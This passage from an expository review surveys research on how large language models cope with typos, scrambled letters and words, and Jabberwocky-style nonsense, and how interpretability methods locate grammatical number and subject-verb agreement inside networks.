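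*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the later layers need the rebuilt words. The researchers cut entire questions into single letters. On an easy science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell only from 96.8 to 93.3 per cent, while that of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6 to 52.8. The researchers then subtracted each rebuilt word from the residual stream at the positions of its letters. Accuracy dropped steeply when they began in the early layers but hardly changed when they began later, presumably because the network had already used the words. This fits the idea that a model restores words early and then processes the text much as usual, although the letters in this experiment were all correct and in the right order.

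### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues went looking for the parts of a network that deal with misspellings. They examined ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each neuron, meaning one unit in the small network of a layer, they compared average activity *s* on three versions of the definitions: clean, misspelled, and correctly spelled but cut into as many tokens as the misspelled version. A neuron's score was

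$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\right).$$

Without the third version, the score would pick out neurons that respond to any split word. The researchers called the top-scoring 0.5 per cent of neurons "typo neurons". These were common in the middle layers of every model family, and also clustered in the early layers of Gemma and the late layers of Llama and Qwen. "Typo heads" were the 1.5 per cent of attention heads whose attention patterns differed most on misspelled text, usually by spreading more evenly over the context.

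They then switched these parts off in Gemma 2 and tested it on 4,900 definitions that it had answered correctly when they were clean. Each cell gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo:

| Switched off | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Random neurons | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.94 |
| Typo neurons | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
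| Random heads | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Typo heads | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.67 |

Removing typo neurons hurt more than removing random ones, so they do something useful. But the loss was at least as large on clean text as on misspelled text: 16 points on clean text against 13 on misspelled text in the smallest model, 7 against 3 in the middle one, and 4 against 4 in the largest. Removing a built-in spelling corrector would not have affected the clean definitions. The evidence that the heads are specialized is even weaker, since removing random heads did more damage in the two larger models. The random draw behind the 0.35 may have happened to include a few heads the model can't do without, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. They also warn that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that a typo merely disturbs.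 On this evidence, models handle misspellings largely with the same machinery they use for ordinary words.

### Scrambled letters

A well-known internet text claims that people can read words with jumbled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place, and they can, though with some difficulty. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, recount how researchers once had to design this ability into their programs. For example, a spelling-correction network from 2017 encoded each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between, so "from" and "form" had the same encoding.

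Sperduti and Moreo found that the ambiguity created by scrambling a word's middle letters matters surprisingly little. Of about 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 become identical to another word when the order of their middle letters is ignored. The researchers took every sentence containing one of these words, blanked the word out, and used BERT, an earlier Google model trained to fill in missing words, to pick the candidate that fitted better. BERT picked the right one in 96.6 per cent of 2.6 million sentences. Because the other words in each sentence were intact, the experiment is better evidence about English than about BERT. English is redundant enough that any program with a word list and some ability to use context could cope with a lot of scrambling.

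*Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 in which GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special design for the task, accurately reconstructed badly scrambled words. Wang, Gu and colleagues studied three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion weights. They scrambled one long word per passage, such as "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and measured at each layer how closely the vector at its last piece matched the vector of the intact word. By the final layer, the match was nearly perfect when a quarter of the middle letters were scrambled, but it reached only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is identity, when all of them were. In the largest model, the match for badly scrambled words declined in the later layers.

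Replacing the other words in the passage with underscores made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the form of the word and hardly use context, whereas Tsuji and colleagues hold that the core of typo repair in the middle layers draws on wide context. The findings may conflict partly because the two groups measured in different places. An attention head receives information only from the current and earlier positions, so the vector at a scrambled word contains nothing from the words after it. If later words clarify its meaning, the effect will appear at later positions and in the answer, which Tsuji and colleagues tested, but not at the word itself.

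Wang and colleagues also report that certain attention heads concentrate on the pieces of scrambled words, and do so more strongly when the scrambling is worse. But their measure adds up attention over all the pieces of a word, and a badly scrambled word probably has more pieces, so some of the increase may come from adding up more pieces.

### Shuffled words

Wang and colleagues summarise several studies from 2021 that found that models based on BERT kept high accuracy on language-understanding tests when the input words were in random order. Some models made confident predictions about text that no person would accept as a sentence. Many of these tests require a simple label, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and a model can often predict the label from the words alone.

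Results are very different for tasks that need an exact word. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested how well two multilingual BERT-type models could fill in a missing word. They got 44 and 33 per cent right in intact sentences and close to zero in fully scrambled ones. Newer models are also sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether pairs of models treat the same sentences as similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer and more in deeper layers, so early layers seem to register mainly which words are present.

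Models can often extract information from text whose words are out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked models for the answers. Accuracy was between 62 and 90 per cent, depending on the model. Shuffling tokens instead, which breaks up the words themselves, reduced accuracy to between 1 and 3 per cent in the two models for which the paper gives figures. Finding the answer in a finished solution is much easier than solving the problem.

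*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests models on scrambled versions of fixed expressions that have only one conventional order. Models frequently explained a scrambled expression's meaning correctly but failed to put it back in order. A program that repaired the expression before interpreting it would have had the right order, so the models apparently reached the meaning some other way.

### What errors cost

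*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in up to 12 languages. Its program imitates real slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed with different hands, and leaves numbers unchanged. At a typo rate of 10 per cent, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its typo-free score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. In the OLMo family, the loss fell from 9.5 per cent in the smallest model to 4.3 per cent in the largest. The Qwen family showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 per cent. Scores kept falling as the typo rate rose to 40 and 70 per cent. Typos lowered scores sharply on school mathematics but only slightly on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Losses also varied by language, with Qwen losing 5.6 per cent in English and 17.5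 per cent in Bengali.

Even a few typos can lower a model's score. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put one wrong character into 5 per cent of the words in a broad knowledge test. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, GPT-4o mini from 82.1 to 74.9, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, from 91.3 to 86.5. GPT-4o mini lost only another six points when the share of misspelled words rose to 75 per cent, so most of its loss came from the first few typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano's score fell even though its written reasoning usually mentioned the typo.

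Other measurements also suggest that neither reasoning nor general ability guarantees tolerance of errors in text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with a tenth of the text corrupted, GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points of accuracy to keyboard errors, more than any other leading system, though the samples had only 100 items. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models, and the one with the best score on clean requests lost nearly nine times as much to typos as a closely related model. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), however, reports small losses, between 0.9 and 4.0 points, for six models given French text with heavy keyboard errors.

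Bad grammar seems to do less harm than bad spelling. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tests six models on instructions with different kinds of mistakes. Spelling errors hurt most, while clumsy phrasing hurt less and sometimes helped. When a model failed, it often corrected the text or explained it word by word, either alongside a translation or in place of one. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models mostly do not copy grammatical errors from non-native English prompts into their replies.

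Ungrammatical text affects a network's internal representations. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe that identifies which words belong together from these representations. The probe made more mistakes on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet is", where the verb doesn't agree with its subject, than on the grammatical versions. It also tended to attach the verb to the nearer noun ("cabinet") as well as to the subject ("keys").

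Loosely organised speech can impair a model's performance more than typos or a wrong verb. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), rewording programming tasks as casual speech lowered the score of one eight-billion-weight model by 20 points, and deleting the filler words did not restore it. Writing "fifty-two" for "52" had no effect. The models failed because they set up the wrong problem, and the improbability of a question's tokens did not predict whether a model would get it wrong. This counts against the idea that models fail on odd input just because its tokens are unfamiliar.

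### Does tolerance rule out a syntactic engine?

According to the argument from tolerance, language models are not syntactic engines, because a syntactic engine can act only on input that its rules cover, and language models handle misspelled and ungrammatical sentences, which break the rules of English. If "syntactic" just means form-driven, the argument fails, because "youneg" is as much a form as "young". But the argument does rule out one version of the stored-rules view, in which a model relies on a fixed grammar that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. Such a model would behave like the three-rule parser, and no language model does.

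But explicit rules need not reject anything. The tokenizer at the front of every one of these models follows stored rules to the letter, and it processes "teh dog barked", "dog the barked" and random keystrokes without complaint. A parser can be just as tolerant. Suppose the small grammar gets a second rule for noun phrases, which allows the noun to come before "the", and each rule gets a probability: 0.99 for the normal order and 0.01 for the reversed one. If each noun and each verb has a probability of 0.5, then

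$$P(\text{the dog barked})=0.99\times0.5\times0.5\approx0.25,$$
$$P(\text{dog the barked})=0.01\times0.5\times0.5=0.0025.$$

The grammar now accepts both strings and strongly prefers the first, and all its rules are still explicit. Deleting the new rule would reduce the probability of both "dog the barked" and "cat the slept" to zero. Probabilities alone would not have been enough, because a string that no rule covers still gets zero. A fully tolerant grammar therefore needs a catch-all rule with a very low probability.

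Error recovery is another option. When the parser finds no structure, it could swap two neighbouring words, charge itself a penalty point and try again, which would turn "dog the barked" into "the dog barked" at a cost of one. Many compilers, the programs that translate computer code into machine instructions, do something similar when a programmer forgets a semicolon: they report the mistake, make a repair or skip ahead, and carry on. For spelling, a program can weigh how common each candidate word *w* is against how likely a typist is to turn it into the typed string *t*:

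$$P(w\mid t)\propto P(w)\,P(t\mid w).$$

A program that applies weighted rules would also get worse gradually as errors increased, because a badly mangled word resembles more candidates. Language models' falling scores therefore don't show that the models lack rules, since the scores are about as consistent with weighted rules as with a network that blends patterns.

Interventions could separate the two. Deleting the swap rule from the parser with error recovery removes its tolerance for swapped words everywhere and doesn't affect how it handles correct sentences. Tsuji and colleagues found nothing like this when they switched off typo neurons, but they grouped all the inserted characters together and chose neurons by how active they were. A more precise experiment would look for whatever lets a model undo one kind of error, such as swapped letters, and remove only that. If the model then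 failed on "hosue" and "gadren" but still handled "houuse" and "house", that would be strong evidence that it had stored something like a rule for swaps.

The familiarity of a misspelling should also make much less difference if a model follows a rule than if it relies on habit. "Teh" is common on the internet, while the same swap in a rare word may never have appeared there, but a rule for swapped letters would treat both alike. Zhao and colleagues' evidence on this is mixed. With 70 per cent typos, a Gemma model scored 38.8 on school mathematics when the typos imitated real slips and 12.0 when they were generated without regard to the keyboard layout, which looks like an effect of familiarity. Yet it scored only 16.4 with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, although some of those replace one word with another.

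An invented word would make a cleaner test. A researcher could define "blick" in the prompt and later write "bilck". A recovery rule that works on any word in the list would apply to "blick" once the definition had added it, while a model that had learned only the common misspellings of common words would not have learned a correction for "bilck".

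## Nonsense text that keeps its sentence structure

A misspelled word keeps most of its letters, so a model can often infer the intended word. An invented word doesn't offer that clue. Lewis Carroll used invented words such as "slithy" and "toves" in his poem "Jabberwocky" (1871). Researchers now call any text "Jabberwocky" if it has invented content words but keeps the grammatical words, endings and word order of ordinary English.

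Readers can still learn something from such text. They can infer from "The gostak distims the doshes", a sentence from 1903, that there is more than one dosh and that a gostak can distim them. A program with a small grammar and a list of endings could infer the same things. It could not determine what a gostak is, but language models can sometimes guess the missing words.

### Translating invented words

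Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in English passages with random nonsense strings and asked chatbots to translate the result into normal English. The strings generally kept the endings of the words they replaced, and a repeated word became the same string each time. The passages kept their punctuation and capital letters, and some also kept their numbers.

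These remnants can be informative. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own, for example that he ate a toasted bagel. But earlier in the same passage, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". People pull up a chair and sit down, and few other things fit both gaps. The models translated the first sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

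Another passage explains that US federal law takes priority over state law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro largely reconstructed it from the nonsense version. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, received a version in which the word BLANK replaced every content word, beginning "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any". The model recovered the legal principle and the whole course of the argument, but it changed the original's example from a Massachusetts law about labels on hearing aids to a Massachusetts law about cigarette packages. Nothing in the blanked text identifies the state, so the model must have supplied Massachusetts from memory, perhaps of this passage or of a real tobacco dispute, such as the 2001 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules on cigarette advertising because federal law overrode them.

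To rule out memorised text, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used writing newer than the models, including an American football report that the sports network ESPN published on the day of the test. Gemini translated "88 plonges for 884 splkechs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards. The numbers probably helped a great deal, because about ten yards per catch is typical of the sport. Gemini also worked out that a team was offering a player a one-year deal for $12 million, but it called the teams the Giants and the Eagles, which are real teams but not the ones in the report.

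The other example was a Reddit post, only a few days old, by someone who wondered whether people in the Netherlands eat raw *ontbijtspek*, a kind of bacon. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The new version kept the situation, in which a couple buy an unfamiliar product, taste it at home, read the label and then find conflicting advice. Many details changed, including the research "in both English and Dutch", which became research on Google and Wikipedia.

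The researchers then restored a single word, changing "the Splud" back to "the Netherlands". o3 now wrote about smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf of a Dutch supermarket, and the shopper searched in English and Dutch. The article "the" had already ruled out most countries, but it fits "United States" as well as "Netherlands". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call the change from pork to beef the only substantive difference left. That is a little generous, because the original package is labelled both "smoked" and "heat thoroughly", which is part of why the writer is confused, whereas in o3's version the label conflicts with Wikipedia.

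### How often it works

A few chosen examples can't show how reliable the ability is. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas promised a full set of results, which appeared in February 2026. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and transcribed speech, each about 250 words long. They used a separate model to turn each original and its translation into vectors and measured how similar the two vectors were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a passage and an unrelated one from the same genre.

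The translations recover meaning, but most are much worse than the showcased examples. One test sentence describes an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture. Given plenty of context, the model translated it as a sentence about a young person playing by a path, which scored 0.64. The average score is in the middle of the range, where Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that their measure is unreliable. A translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same there as one with the wrong gist and some right details.

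Memory explains the best results. An excerpt from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, and the translation even included the narrator's surname, Pirrip, which grammar could not supply. Lupyan and Yang argue that a "stochastic parrot", a critics' name for a system that strings words together by probability, could not do this even if it had been trained on the book. Finding a stored text from little more than its grammatical words and punctuation is impressive, but the surname still came from memory. Memory explains much less about ordinary cases. When Lupyan and Yang compared passages on the same topics, those in the training data averaged 0.69 and new ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A new student essay scored 0.92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54.

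Lupyan and Yang also removed clues from the texts to see which ones mattered. Translations got worse without punctuation, numbers or prepositions, and passages with a larger share of grammatical words were translated better. Replacing every invented word with BLANK made no difference on average, though some translations became unrecognisable and others improved a lot. This is surprising because BLANK hides which words are repeated, and repeated words were easier to translate in the normal nonsense version. They may have been easier because repeated words tend to be central to the topic, which the rest of the passage already reveals.

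The best predictor of whether a model would recover a word was how common the word is in English. "Thank", "think" and "know" were among the easiest, while nouns were among the hardest. This need not be a weakness, since preferring common words is a good way to guess a hidden one. Context also affected the guesses: models translated "my BLANK and I" as "my partner and I" or "my spouse and I" in one passage, but in a passage about training a dog, the same blank could become "dog".

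Sentence structure seems to be less useful to models in much shorter texts. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests whether models understand what a sentence pattern implies. After a sentence such as "Anna bought Tom a gift", a model should assign a higher probability to Tom having received the gift than to Anna having received it. The test has about 43,000 such items covering nine patterns. GPT-5 did well on most of the patterns, and Llama 3.1 70B did well on some. When invented words replaced the ordinary ones, Llama's accuracy fell to slightly above chance, although people could still interpret the patterns.

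The two sets of results are compatible, because a pair of short sentences contains far fewer clues than 250 words and Llama 3.1 answers without writing out any reasoning. Smaller models and models that do not reason in writing also mostly fail Lupyan and Yang's task.

People may also be better at this than they expect. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a Jabberwocky children's story of about 600 words. Afterwards, 38 per cent correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket". None of those who had not read the story chose it.

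### "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

Sentence structure can also mislead a model. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence of parts of speech but means nothing. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model could still answer it with "France".

The researchers trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes further on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Paris and France, and the model had to supply the second. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

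The researchers then reworded the prompts. Synonyms, antonyms and random words all kept the sequence of parts of speech, while paraphrases changed it. They also tried each kind of fact with sequences that belonged to other kinds. In this table for the instruction-tuned models, each cell gives accuracy with the fact's own sequence, then with a borrowed one:

| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
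| As in training | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the training wording, a borrowed sequence lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model lost at least as much as the smallest. With the fact's own sequence, antonyms barely lowered accuracy. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT News summary of the study, Zewe reports that models often gave the right answer even to complete nonsense. But with random words, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", accuracy was only 13 to 24 per cent, so models can answer "France" to such a question but usually do not.

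If the models had relied on parts of speech alone, random words would have worked as well as antonyms. The models may have been responding largely to grammatical words, which also helped in the Jabberwocky experiments. The antonym version of the country sentence, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", keeps the original's "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the random-word version, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". The antonyms also don't reverse the meaning very clearly, because something that lacks a detachment is presumably attached.

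The errors with borrowed sequences are more reasonable than they look. One model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was Spain, but the model wrote "province" because in training this sentence pattern had appeared with facts about what kind of thing something is. The wording was equally vague for every kind of fact, so the pattern was the only clue to which kind was expected. Relying on the pattern would be a serious fault only if the words made the topic clear, as when a model answers "France" to a question about what people eat in Paris.

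Shaib and colleagues also tested models without giving them extra training. When synonyms replaced the original wording in a task that involved judging the sentiment of tweets, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 in OLMo 2 7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 in GPT-4o mini and from 0.69 to 0.36 in GPT-4o. The researchers describe the GPT-4o results as speculative because they don't know whether its training included this dataset. They also counted a prompt pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it did not. A model that fails on a prompt is likely to fail on a near copy with synonyms, so accuracy would drop even if the model had never linked patterns with topics. These tests are therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment with extra training.

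That study included no reasoning models, but newer systems also react to superficial features of a prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for such failures in leading models of late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 responded with a computer program to a few plain sentences about what to do in different weather, each beginning with "if". Murray and colleagues trace these habits to the way developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a batch share a style, a model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to the style. The failures usually persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts slightly. Because the researchers searched specifically for failures, the results don't show how common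 they are in normal use.

### Internal representations of nonsense

Sentence structure also makes some difference to a network's internal activity. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* found that scrambling word order makes models less alike in which sentences they represent as similar. In a test with invented words, the researchers took 750 natural sentences and removed the meaning of the words, the sentence structure, or both. The program Wuggy supplied invented words with the length and typical letter patterns of the real ones. For each of 16 open models, the researchers measured the distance between the vectors of every pair of sentences, then calculated how closely the distances matched between models.

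Natural sentences produced the most agreement, and it was still about 0.48 after an invented word replaced one noun, verb or adjective. Lists of real content words in random order scored 0.38, Jabberwocky sentences 0.34 and lists of invented words 0.31. So when the words were invented, sentence structure raised agreement by only 0.03. Lists of invented words have neither meaning nor structure, yet they score nearly as high as Jabberwocky sentences, so most of the agreement about Jabberwocky sentences probably comes from cruder features, such as their length or the letters in them. The differences between the three kinds of degraded text were even smaller with a different set of stimuli, written by people.

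These numbers are compatible with the successful translations. The 16 models have at most about seven billion weights, and small models mostly fail to translate Jabberwocky. The researchers also averaged the vectors over each sentence, which could hide differences at particular words, and two models can agree about a sentence and both be wrong. But the small effect of structure is consistent with Oba and Sugawara's finding that single sentences of nonsense give a model very little information.

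### Structure as evidence about meaning

In both the Jabberwocky and the "Paris clouded" experiments, models treat sentence structure as evidence about meaning. Suppose a reader has to decide whether a nonsense passage is about football or cooking, and notices a structure *s*, such as "88 somethings for 884 somethings". By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{football}\mid s)}{P(\text{cooking}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{football})}{P(s\mid \text{cooking})}\times\frac{P(\text{football})}{P(\text{cooking})}.$$

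If the two topics are equally likely to begin with and the structure is 50 times as common in writing about football, the odds of football are 50 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. Most structures are much weaker evidence, but 250 words contain many of them. In the training data that Shaib and colleagues made, each sequence of parts of speech occurred with only one kind of fact, so the first ratio on the right was practically infinite and no other clue could outweigh it. The same way of guessing that reconstructs a football report therefore gives wrong answers when a pattern appears with a new topic. The equation describes what the models do, but none of these experiments shows that a network calculates anything like it.

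Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a critical reply to Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, argues that the reconstructions show no sign of thought. The legal passage, it says, kept the structure of a familiar text, and this structure evoked the rest. It also quotes Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. The explanation is plausible for the legal passage and certainly for *Great Expectations*. It is weaker for the Reddit post, which could not have been in the models' training data, although many similar posts no doubt were. In any case, a model can use form to translate nonsense without applying stored rules.

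Stored grammar rules could help a model reconstruct the text. A rule with a slot for any noun applies to "zawk", which models treat as a noun. But such a rule treats all nouns alike, so it can be used to work out only that he did something to some kind of thing. To recover "chair", a model needs to know what people pull up before they sit down. The other reconstructions also needed knowledge of the world, in their case of federal law, typical football statistics and Dutch supermarkets.

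Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast this with a calculator, which adds any two numbers by the same procedure. In their view, models make sense of nonsense only by "thoroughly collapsing content and process". They compare what a model learns to the constructions described by the linguist Adele Goldberg, which range from fixed idioms to general sentence patterns. For example, "to jog ___ memory" has a slot that accepts "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". Patterns like this resemble rules, but they don't work on every item of the right grammatical type, as a rule should.

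Still, a syntactic engine that stores rules could also use knowledge of the world. Dennett's cliff program combined stored facts with rules. A similar program could parse "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" with a fixed grammar, find words that fit the gaps, and use an encyclopedia to score them against the rest of the passage. If it were good enough, its translations might look much like a language model's. The experiments are evidence against a grammar working alone, but they don't rule out a grammar as one component.

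Lupyan and Yang go further and argue that a system with this ability cannot have "firewalls" between grammar, word meaning and general knowledge. But the imaginary program keeps its grammar separate and passes the results on. Lupyan and Yang say they have only a very vague idea of the mechanism, and do not know whether models first identify the topic and then the words, or build up the topic from small patterns. Translations alone cannot show whether a network represents grammar separately from information about chairs.

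## How grammar is represented in a trained network

Subject-verb agreement is a convenient part of English grammar to look for inside a network because the rule is short. A present-tense verb takes its form from its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". But other nouns can come between the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. A system that follows sentence structure will choose "are", and one that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is".

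### The keys to the cabinet

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is a poor test of grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) give the example of GPT-2, which assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

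The agreement test changes only the verb. A researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next token. If "are" gets 0.05 and "is" gets 0.01, the model passes, even if "were" is more probable than either. Knowing about cabinets doesn't help. Counting short sequences of words doesn't help either, because the last three words, "to the cabinet", favour "is".

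Linzen and colleagues introduced the test for language models in 2016, using a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that these networks were nearly perfect when the verb came right after its subject but did much worse on sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smiles". GPT-2 did better. Futrell and Mahowald report that it preferred the correct verb every time the subject was plural and 79 per cent of the time when it was singular. People score 85 per cent on this task.

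GPT-2 always gave "is" a higher probability after a singular subject than after a plural one in an otherwise identical sentence, even when it wrongly favored "are" after the singular subject. In those errors, the subject shifted the probability in the right direction, but not far enough. Under a simple rule, the subject alone would determine the verb. In GPT-2, the subject seems to be one strong influence among several, although a weighted rule could produce the same probabilities.

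### Learning from ambiguous sentences

GPT-2 may have been trained on so many sentences like the one about the keys that it doesn't need a general rule. To control the training data, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on 50,000 artificial sentences. In all of these, the rule "agree with the subject" and the rule "agree with the nearest noun" gave the same verb, as in "my zebra by the yak swims". They then tested the models on 10,000 sentences where the two rules give different verbs, such as "my zebras by the yak swim".

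The training sentences fit both rules equally well, yet the models learned to make the verb agree with the subject. In none of those sentences would agreeing with the nearest noun have given the wrong verb form. Futrell and Mahowald, like Millière and Buckner, describe the training text as containing only subjects right next to their verbs, which is slightly too strong, since "by the yak" separates "the zebra" from its verb.

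The training objective affected whether networks learned rules based on sentence structure. Ahuja and colleagues tested five objectives on five tasks, which included turning statements into questions and active sentences into passive ones. Only ordinary language modelling, which trains the network to predict every token of the text, consistently led to such rules. Some other objectives, such as training the network only on the answer it has to produce, often did not.

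To explain this preference, the researchers wrote two kinds of grammar for the artificial sentences, one that builds phrases and one that strings words together in a line. They compared them by

$$P(\text{grammar}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{grammar})\times P(\text{data}\mid\text{grammar}),$$

where simpler grammars get a higher value for the first term on the right. The phrase-building grammar usually won. In one case the linear grammar won, and there the transformers also failed to learn the structural rule. This suggests that the networks favour whatever describes their data most simply. It doesn't show that a network contains either grammar.

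Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads from a model and found two subnetworks, one that followed the structural rule and one that followed the linear rule. Both persisted throughout training, although the whole model behaved mostly according to one of the rules. When the researchers added training examples that only the structural rule fits, they no longer found both subnetworks. This result helps address a concern about the method. Choosing which heads to keep is itself a kind of training, so it might create a rule-following subnetwork that plays no part in the intact model. But if the search could produce any subnetwork, it should still have found both after the examples were added.

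### Reading and reversing number

The simplest probe for number consists of one direction, a list of numbers $w$ as long as the vectors in the network. The probe multiplies $w$ with a vector $h$, number by number, and adds up the results. A score above zero might mean plural and one below zero singular. If $w$ has length 1, a researcher can remove the information or reverse it:

$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-(w\cdot h)\,w,\qquad h_{\text{reversed}}=h-2(w\cdot h)\,w .$$

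Suppose $h$ is (2, 1) and $w$ is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 2. Removing the information changes $h$ to (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0. Reversing it changes $h$ to (−0.4, −2.2), with a score of −2. In a real network, $h$ has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and both operations change only its component along $w$.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) uses this kind of intervention on BERT. Changing the encoding of number changed how accurately BERT chose verb forms, as the researchers predicted. The encoding starts at the subject's position and has moved to the verb's by the last layer. If the sentence contains another clue, such as a second verb that agrees with the same subject, the information also spreads to other positions in the middle layers. Millière and Buckner cite a similar 2022 result from Lasri and colleagues,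 who erased number from a model's activations and found that its agreement got worse.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the idea to six models, from GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. The researchers look for the axis along which small changes to the final vector most affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. They used 600 prompts per model, but 64 were enough to identify the axis. As the model writes freely, they can then reverse its vector along this axis at each step where verbs are probable enough for agreement to matter. Their program, not the axis, selects these steps.

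### From the noun to the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced the path of number in more detail, mainly in Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 70 million weights, and repeated part of the analysis on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

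$$h\approx\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $z_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly every feature. A feature that is strong on "dogs", "lamps" and "women" but weak on "dog", "lamp" and "woman" may mark the plural.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. To measure the model's preference they compared the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, because "is" and "are" alone would have mixed up number with other things, such as a preference for a following "-ing" form. They then copied a feature's strength from one sentence of a pair into the other and calculated how much of the difference in verb preference this accounted for:

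$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{preference after the change}-\text{original preference}}{\text{preference in the other sentence}-\text{original preference}} .$$

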